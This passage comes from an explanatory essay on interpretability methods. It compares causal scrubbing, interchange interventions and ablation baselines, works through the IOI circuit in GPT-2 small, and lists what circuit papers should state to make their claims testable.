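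Interchange interventions can expose an error that scrubbing misses. Suppose a researcher claims that two heads each detect parity and that the model answers "even" only if both signal "even", but one head actually has no effect on the answer. Scrubbing preserves parity in both heads, so the model keeps answering correctly and the explanation passes. If the experimenter instead runs the model on 36 and replaces the unused head's activation with the one from 57, the explanation predicts "odd", but the model still answers "even".

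Scrubbing has an advantage when the explanation omits components, because it randomises them. If an experimenter instead swaps one variable at a time, the omitted components keep running on the base input and can still supply information about the other variables. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each of the three methods it compares accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

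Both methods need an explanation to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* mentions this as a limitation of interchange interventions. A researcher who tests the wrong matches between variables and network parts may miss a structure that is there.

### Ablation and scrubbing in one framework

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues use it to describe ordinary circuit tests with just three variables: the input, a switch and the output. When the switch is off, the output is whatever the full network produces. When the switch is on, the experimenter has overwritten the connections outside the circuit, and the output should still show the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. The hypothesis holds exactly if the network behaves as this small model predicts.

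In this description, the experimenter supplies the replacement values. These can be zeros, averages or activations from other inputs, so the framework makes the choice of baseline explicit but does not determine which one to use.

Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing with the same three variables, except that turning on the switch now means applying the whole set of swaps. Although scrubbing starts from a detailed explanation, it uses the explanation only to decide which inputs may replace one another. The experimenter never changes a variable in the explanation to see whether the network changes in the same way. The description is fair, but it doesn't show how much the choice of swaps can reveal. The standard induction account and its refinements would all have the same three-variable form, yet their scores ranged from 35% to 91%.

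Their version of the algorithm also draws a new random input for each unimportant connection, whereas Redwood Research's uses the same random input for all the unimportant connections into a node. The two versions can therefore give the same written explanation different scores.

### False explanations that pass

Scrubbing groups inputs only by the value of the explained variable. "The number is even" and "the number is odd" divide the inputs the same way, so the test can't distinguish them. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If all the even numbers and none of the odd ones were printed in red, a head that detects red would pass as a parity head.

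The dataset also limits the swaps. If an explanation involves particular names at six particular positions in a text, probably no other text in the dataset will match. The original is then the only permitted replacement, so the test checks nothing. Continuous variables cause a similar problem because the method requires values to match exactly. *Causal scrubbing* calls this requirement inconsistent, since researchers accept explanations that preserve performance only approximately.

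A false explanation can even make the model appear better than it is. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a model is asked for one bit that it can't work out. In easy mode, it gets 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard mode, it gets 10 or loses 20. It can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which gives an average of 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

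Suppose someone claims that in hard mode the model gives the correct answer. For a hard input whose answer is 1, scrubbing can substitute any input on which the explanation predicts a 1. Half of these are easy inputs on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore answers half of the hard inputs correctly and averages 5 points on them. Its overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the real model's.

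If this were the only mistake, a score far above the model's would reveal it. But the excess could offset an omission elsewhere, making the total look right. Errors can also cancel when an explanation leaves out both components that help produce the correct answer and components that inhibit it, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

A reader of the appendix raised a related objection, that average loss can hide a complete change in the model's outputs. Suppose a network has learned sin(x), but the experimenter measures its squared error on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that outputs cos(x) has the same average error over a full cycle. The reader proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the originals.

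The reply was that this depends on what one wants to explain. To explain how the network computes sin(x), one should measure how far its output is from sin(x). Comparing outputs would also require the explanation to account for random quirks of the model, and it would still miss omissions that cancel out, as when a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) and the explanation names only one term. However, according to the same reply, comparing outputs would let fewer false explanations through. Using both measures seems sensible where the quirks are small.

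Computation is a more practical limit. The procedure draws separate inputs for every path, so it may have to compute the same component many times. If an explanation has ten layers with two variables each, and every variable depends on both variables in the layer before, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. In a comment, one of the researchers confirmed that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

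Redwood Research proposes catching false explanations by letting an adversary add details. The combined explanation permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If the score then changes a lot, the original left out something that matters. In the guessing game, the adversary could add the distinction between easy and hard mode. Hard inputs could then replace only other hard inputs, the model would go back to answering "I don't know", and the average would return to 0.25. The researchers had no general way to combine two explanations that divide the model's computation into incompatible parts, and they suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

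## Which baseline matches which claim?

In causal scrubbing, the explanation under test determines the replacement values. In an ordinary ablation, the researcher has to choose a baseline that matches the claim, so the claim must be precise enough to show which baseline tests it. The table lists six common claims about a part of a network, which may be a single head or everything outside a circuit, with the baseline that tests each one. A claim passes if the predicted result occurs.

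| Claim | Baseline | Predicted result | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network can run without this part's output | Zero | The behaviour survives | That the intact network makes no use of the part, since a backup may have taken over |
| The network needs nothing from it that varies across the task inputs | Mean over those inputs | The behaviour survives | That its average output is dispensable |
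| Any value it naturally takes on the task inputs would do | Marginal resample | The behaviour survives on every draw | That one could remove the part, since each draw supplies one of its usual values |
| It carries the difference between these two inputs | Paired resample | The answer changes to the counterfactual's | That it carries nothing else, or that it works out the difference itself |
| The network needs no information about the input from it, if one may refit a constant | Optimal | The loss stays low on new prompts | That the intact network ignores the part, or that its usual values would do |
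| It carries this variable and nothing else that the network uses | Resampling with the variable held fixed | The behaviour survives | That the network uses the variable at all |

Paired resampling can also test the opposite claim, that a part does not carry the difference between two inputs. If the claim is true, resampling that part should leave the answer unchanged. When researchers test a whole circuit, they make this claim about everything outside it.

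A head that contributes nothing would pass the last test in the table for any variable. Showing that a head carries a variable therefore also requires changing the variable and checking whether the answer changes as predicted, as in the interchange interventions described earlier.

It is also worth checking individual prompts before accepting a pass under any of these baselines, because gains and losses across prompts can cancel in an average score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of false hypotheses that pass this way.

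### One sentence, six claims

"This head passes later heads information about which name was repeated" is a fair description of an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small, but it means something different under each ablation baseline.

In the next table, the clean prompt is "Mary and John … John", and the intact model's logit difference is 3.55. Wang and colleagues got the numbers by swapping all the S-inhibition heads at once, so swapping a single head should have a smaller effect.

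| Baseline | Precise claim | Reference inputs | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model can't reliably choose between Mary and John without this head's output | None | Logit difference well below 3.55 |
| Mean | The model needs something from this head that varies between IOI prompts | IOI prompts, with the repeated name first and second equally often | Logit difference near 0 |
| Marginal resample | This head's output has to fit the current prompt | A random IOI prompt, with either order of names | About 2.45 if the repeated name is in the same place, −1.96 if not |
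| Paired resample | This head's output differs according to whether "John" or "Mary" is the repeated name, and the model uses the difference | "Mary and John … Mary" | About −3.16, so the model now prefers "John" |
| Optimal | No fixed output from this head would let the model do the task | IOI prompts for fitting the constant, and different ones for testing | A large loss remains even with the best constant |
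| Variable held fixed | Which name was repeated is all that the model uses from this head | Any IOI prompt that repeats "John" | Logit difference stays near 3.55 |

The measured swaps agree with the claim for paired resampling but contradict the last claim, because these heads also encode where the repeated name first appeared. About half of the IOI prompts that repeat "John" mention him before the other person, and swapping in the heads' output from such a prompt changed the logit difference to −0.99. A better claim would mention both the repeated name and where it first appeared, and its reference inputs would be prompts like "Alice and John … John".

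The prediction for mean ablation also depends on the reference inputs. If the repeated name came second in all of them, as it does in the clean prompt, their average would preserve the position signal. The logit difference would then fall only to about 2.45, and the head would look much less important.

The words "later heads" add a claim about the route the effect takes. None of these tests checks that claim, because replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. It can distinguish a head that acts through a later head from one that affects the output directly while the later head only adjusts the strength of the effect. Replacing the first head's whole output can't distinguish these two cases.

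*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* provides some evidence about the route. The experiment ran GPT-2 small on prompts with the second "John" changed to "Mary", then restored the S-inhibition heads' original outputs. This nearly restored the name movers' original attention and brought the logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. The name movers are therefore probably among the "later heads".

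### When the baselines disagree

A part can pass under one baseline and fail under another, and both results can be correct. The pattern of passes and failures often suggests what the network needs from the part, although each pattern has more than one possible explanation.

If ablating a part hurts performance only when its output is set to zero, later layers probably need a constant that the part supplies, though zero may also do damage because it is far from the part's usual values. Testing other constants would help separate these explanations. If later layers need the average output, performance should get worse as the constant moves away from the average in most directions. If the problem is specific to zero, many other constants should work about as well as the average.

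If the constant matters, replacing the part's output with its average over ordinary web text can show whether the constant is specific to the task. The replacement should hurt task performance only if the part supplies something that ordinary text mostly lacks.

The Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept 14% to 68% accuracy under mean ablation, but almost none in the larger models under zero ablation. Zero ablation may have removed a constant that mean ablation preserves, but the choice of units also had a large effect. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components gave the larger models 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation, compared with at most 0.5% when only the selected connections were kept. The unselected connections evidently supply something the model needs. Replacing only those connections with their averages, while everything else outside the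 circuit stays at zero, would test whether it is a constant.

When a part passes under mean ablation but fails under resampling, the resampled activations may be disrupting the rest of the network. Grouping the source prompts by correct answer can help test this. If the failures come from source prompts whose answer differs from the original prompt's, and the model tends to give that different answer, the resampled activations are inserting evidence for it. If source prompts with the same answer also cause failures, the resampled activations may be inconsistent with activations elsewhere in the network. Drawing only from prompts with the same template should then help.

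The opposite explanation is that resampling is right and mean ablation is too lenient. In the example with three modules, setting M2 to its mean activated a backup, so M2 looked irrelevant although the model normally relied on it. To test for this, a researcher can ablate the suspected backups with and without the part running, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. If ablating the backups does much more damage when the part is also ablated, the passing result under mean ablation depended on the backups.

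A part that passes under marginal resampling but fails under mean ablation probably has an average output that it never actually produces, like the component with output (a − 5)². One can test this by replacing the part's output with a single real activation, held constant across prompts, and repeating this with other real activations. If each of these constants works on every prompt and the average doesn't, the average is the problem. The resampling result also needs rechecking, because gains on some draws may have cancelled losses on others.

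This explanation is less secure when the part passed under paired resampling, because a matched prompt can supply information that the circuit lacks. The two Docstring circuits in *Circuit Condensation* that scored 0.00 under mean ablation could have failed for either reason. Marginal resampling would help to determine which. If the circuits passed, the averages would have caused the earlier failures, while if they failed, that would suggest they had relied on information from the matched prompts. The extra training that produced these circuits probably didn't cause the failures, since circuits in the original models were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of their connections was ablated.

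Two baselines can also disagree because they apply different doses, in Ahmad and colleagues' sense of the term. For tasks with matched prompts, a researcher can calculate the dose for each replacement and compare the baselines on pairs that received similar doses. If the baselines agree on those pairs, the difference in dose caused the original disagreement.

*A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, part of an online collection of tests for interpretability claims, treats disagreement between ablation methods as a defect. It describes a score for how much their results differ, and takes a high score as a sign that the causal conclusions depend on the method. This warning is useful to anyone who claims that a part doesn't matter in any sense. But if the claim is only that the model doesn't need the variation in a part's output, a failure under zero ablation doesn't count against it.

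### Is there a correct baseline?

Miller and colleagues think the baseline is part of the task, so a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit. They think some other choices in an ablation test do have a right answer. If a hypothesis specifies connections, the test should ablate connections, and if it specifies token positions, the test should ablate specific positions. They argue that the right replacement value depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain.

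Redwood Research prefers resampling for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter. *Causal scrubbing* argues that zero and mean ablation force the component to act as a fixed bias, which is unlikely to represent what it contributes. With resampling, researchers must still choose whether to draw the activations of several components from the same input or from different ones.

Li and Janson make the strongest case for a single method. They ask how well the model could have performed without a component, and call optimal ablation "in a certain sense" the canonical way to answer. They add that paired resampling may be impossible for some tasks because no suitable pairs exist. They concede that optimal ablation may not remove spoofing entirely, because every possible constant might convey some information to later layers. Their argument is persuasive for that question, but a fitted constant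 that activates a backup would give the wrong answer to a researcher who wants to know which components the intact model uses.

People who use mean ablation often want to leave out what all examples of a task have in common or, like OpenAI, want a stricter test than matched prompts provide.

Mean ablation also provides a convenient zero point for scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures circuits on a scale where 0 is the model with every node ablated and 1 is the full model. A perfect circuit scores 1 when everything outside it is ablated and 0 when the circuit is ablated instead. With resampling, the zero point would vary from draw to draw.

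In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' results, a commenter asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just replace activations, and that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The commenter explained that they had meant averaging the result of resampling over all the reference inputs, which takes more compute.

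Let F(x, v) be the model's score on prompt x with the value v written in, and let a′ be an activation from a random reference input. The commenter's proposal was that both methods approximate the same quantity:

- expensive resampling: E[F(x, a′)]
- one draw: F(x, a′)
- mean ablation: F(x, E[a′])

A single draw gives the right result on average but is noisy. Mean ablation avoids the noise, but it is biased if the score is nonlinear in the activation. For a nearly linear score such as logit difference, it may well be a good substitute.

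Mean ablation can be a poor substitute for marginal resampling when measuring accuracy. In the earlier example of a circuit that supplies a third of the lead, both baselines gave the same average lead, but the model was right every time under mean ablation and only half the time under marginal resampling. A researcher may also choose mean ablation to test whether a fixed output from the ablated components is enough.

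The commenter thought that a clear enough question has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and the researcher agreed. Much of the dispute seems to come from people asking different questions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model's response to values it never produces can be evidence of how it normally works.

### Published advice

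Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise using activations from another prompt instead of zeros or means in most situations, because the experimenter can then choose which property to change. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the experimenter can use activations from an Italian version to locate where the model represents the language, or activations from "The Louvre is in" to locate where it handles the landmark.

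They recommend small changes for exploration, which help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything in the hypothesis. For IOI, this means changing all the names, as the ABC prompts do. The researcher then replaces everything outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives.

The direction of the replacement matters too. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Inserting a corrupted activation for either A or B into a clean run breaks the behaviour, so this direction finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run does nothing. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting one at a time misses both. A head and its backup are like this second case, so an experimenter who only corrupts clean runs may overlook them.

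*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing key tokens with similar ones, and adding Gaussian noise only where no suitable replacement exists. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the noise seemed to disrupt the model's normal mechanism. The name mover heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58 on clean prompts. With noise, they split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21), and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference.

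The same researchers suggest corrupting different tokens in turn. When they changed the second "John", they found only one of the three name movers using logit difference. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with almost every method. They also prefer logit difference to probability. After a switch to three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of about 0.0005. A component that lowers this probability further is almost impossible to detect, so they found the negative name movers with logit difference but not with probability.

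*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, uses zero ablation to test how sensitive a model is to losing a head. It sensibly treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal", and notes that mean or counterfactual ablation is often preferable for finding a minimal circuit.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, explains when to use each of its three patching modes and warns that patching, especially with zeros, can produce off-distribution activations. The library uses a dataset's existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The responses in a pair may differ in almost every word, so a successful patch would only show that a component carries something that differs between them. The library also matches activations by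 token position, which may combine unrelated parts of the two texts.

### What a paper has to state

A circuit claim is definite only if another researcher could run the same test and know whether it had passed. Zhang and colleagues define a task by its prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, and they add the patching setting when they evaluate a circuit. Together with the sources of variation described in earlier sections, this suggests that a paper should state:

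- the model, the prompts and the correct answers
- the parts in the circuit, including any token positions, and whether the test replaces whole outputs or single connections
- whether the test overwrites the circuit or its complement, and what runs as usual
- the baseline and the reference inputs, with the number of prompts behind any average and how they were grouped
- for resampling, whether the ablated parts share one draw, and for optimal ablation, which prompts the constants were fitted on
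- the score, how it is averaged, how much it varies between prompts, and what result would count as a failure

For the IOI circuit, a definite claim might be: "On prompts from the 15 templates, with both name orders equally common, GPT-2 small keeps at least 80% of its average logit difference when we replace every head output outside the circuit with its average at the same position over 100 ABC prompts from the same template. The MLP layers run as usual." The 80% threshold is only an example, but without one it is unclear what result would refute the claim.

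It also helps to state what the result does not mean, as *Circuit Condensation* does for its counts of connections. That paper uses the same baseline for all the circuits whose sizes it compares.

Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results, because trying several gives a false claim more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing under each of five baselines. If the results were independent, its chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Results from real baselines are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%. In the IOI re-tests, reasonable variations of the test gave scores from below 0% to above 100%.

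Choosing the baseline after seeing the results also lets the results determine the claim. Suppose a researcher finds that a circuit fails under zero ablation, then reports only that it passes under mean ablation. The claim has changed from "the network works without the other components" to "the network doesn't need the variation in the other components' activations". The written explanation may stay the same, leaving readers unable to detect the change.

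In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible versions of mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. The test may have been insensitive, or the groups may differ mainly in their average outputs, which would itself be a finding. A researcher who discards a baseline because it shows little difference can't tell which explanation is correct.

Researchers can still try several baselines while exploring. Ahmad and colleagues kept exploration separate from testing by fixing their list of units before running any dose and freezing the fitted lines before measuring the doses that tested them. A researcher studying a circuit could similarly compare baselines on one set of prompts, write down the claim and the baseline that tests it, and then run that test on new prompts. If the claim fails, they can still propose a weaker one with a different baseline,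 but they should report the failure and test the new claim on prompts they haven't used yet.
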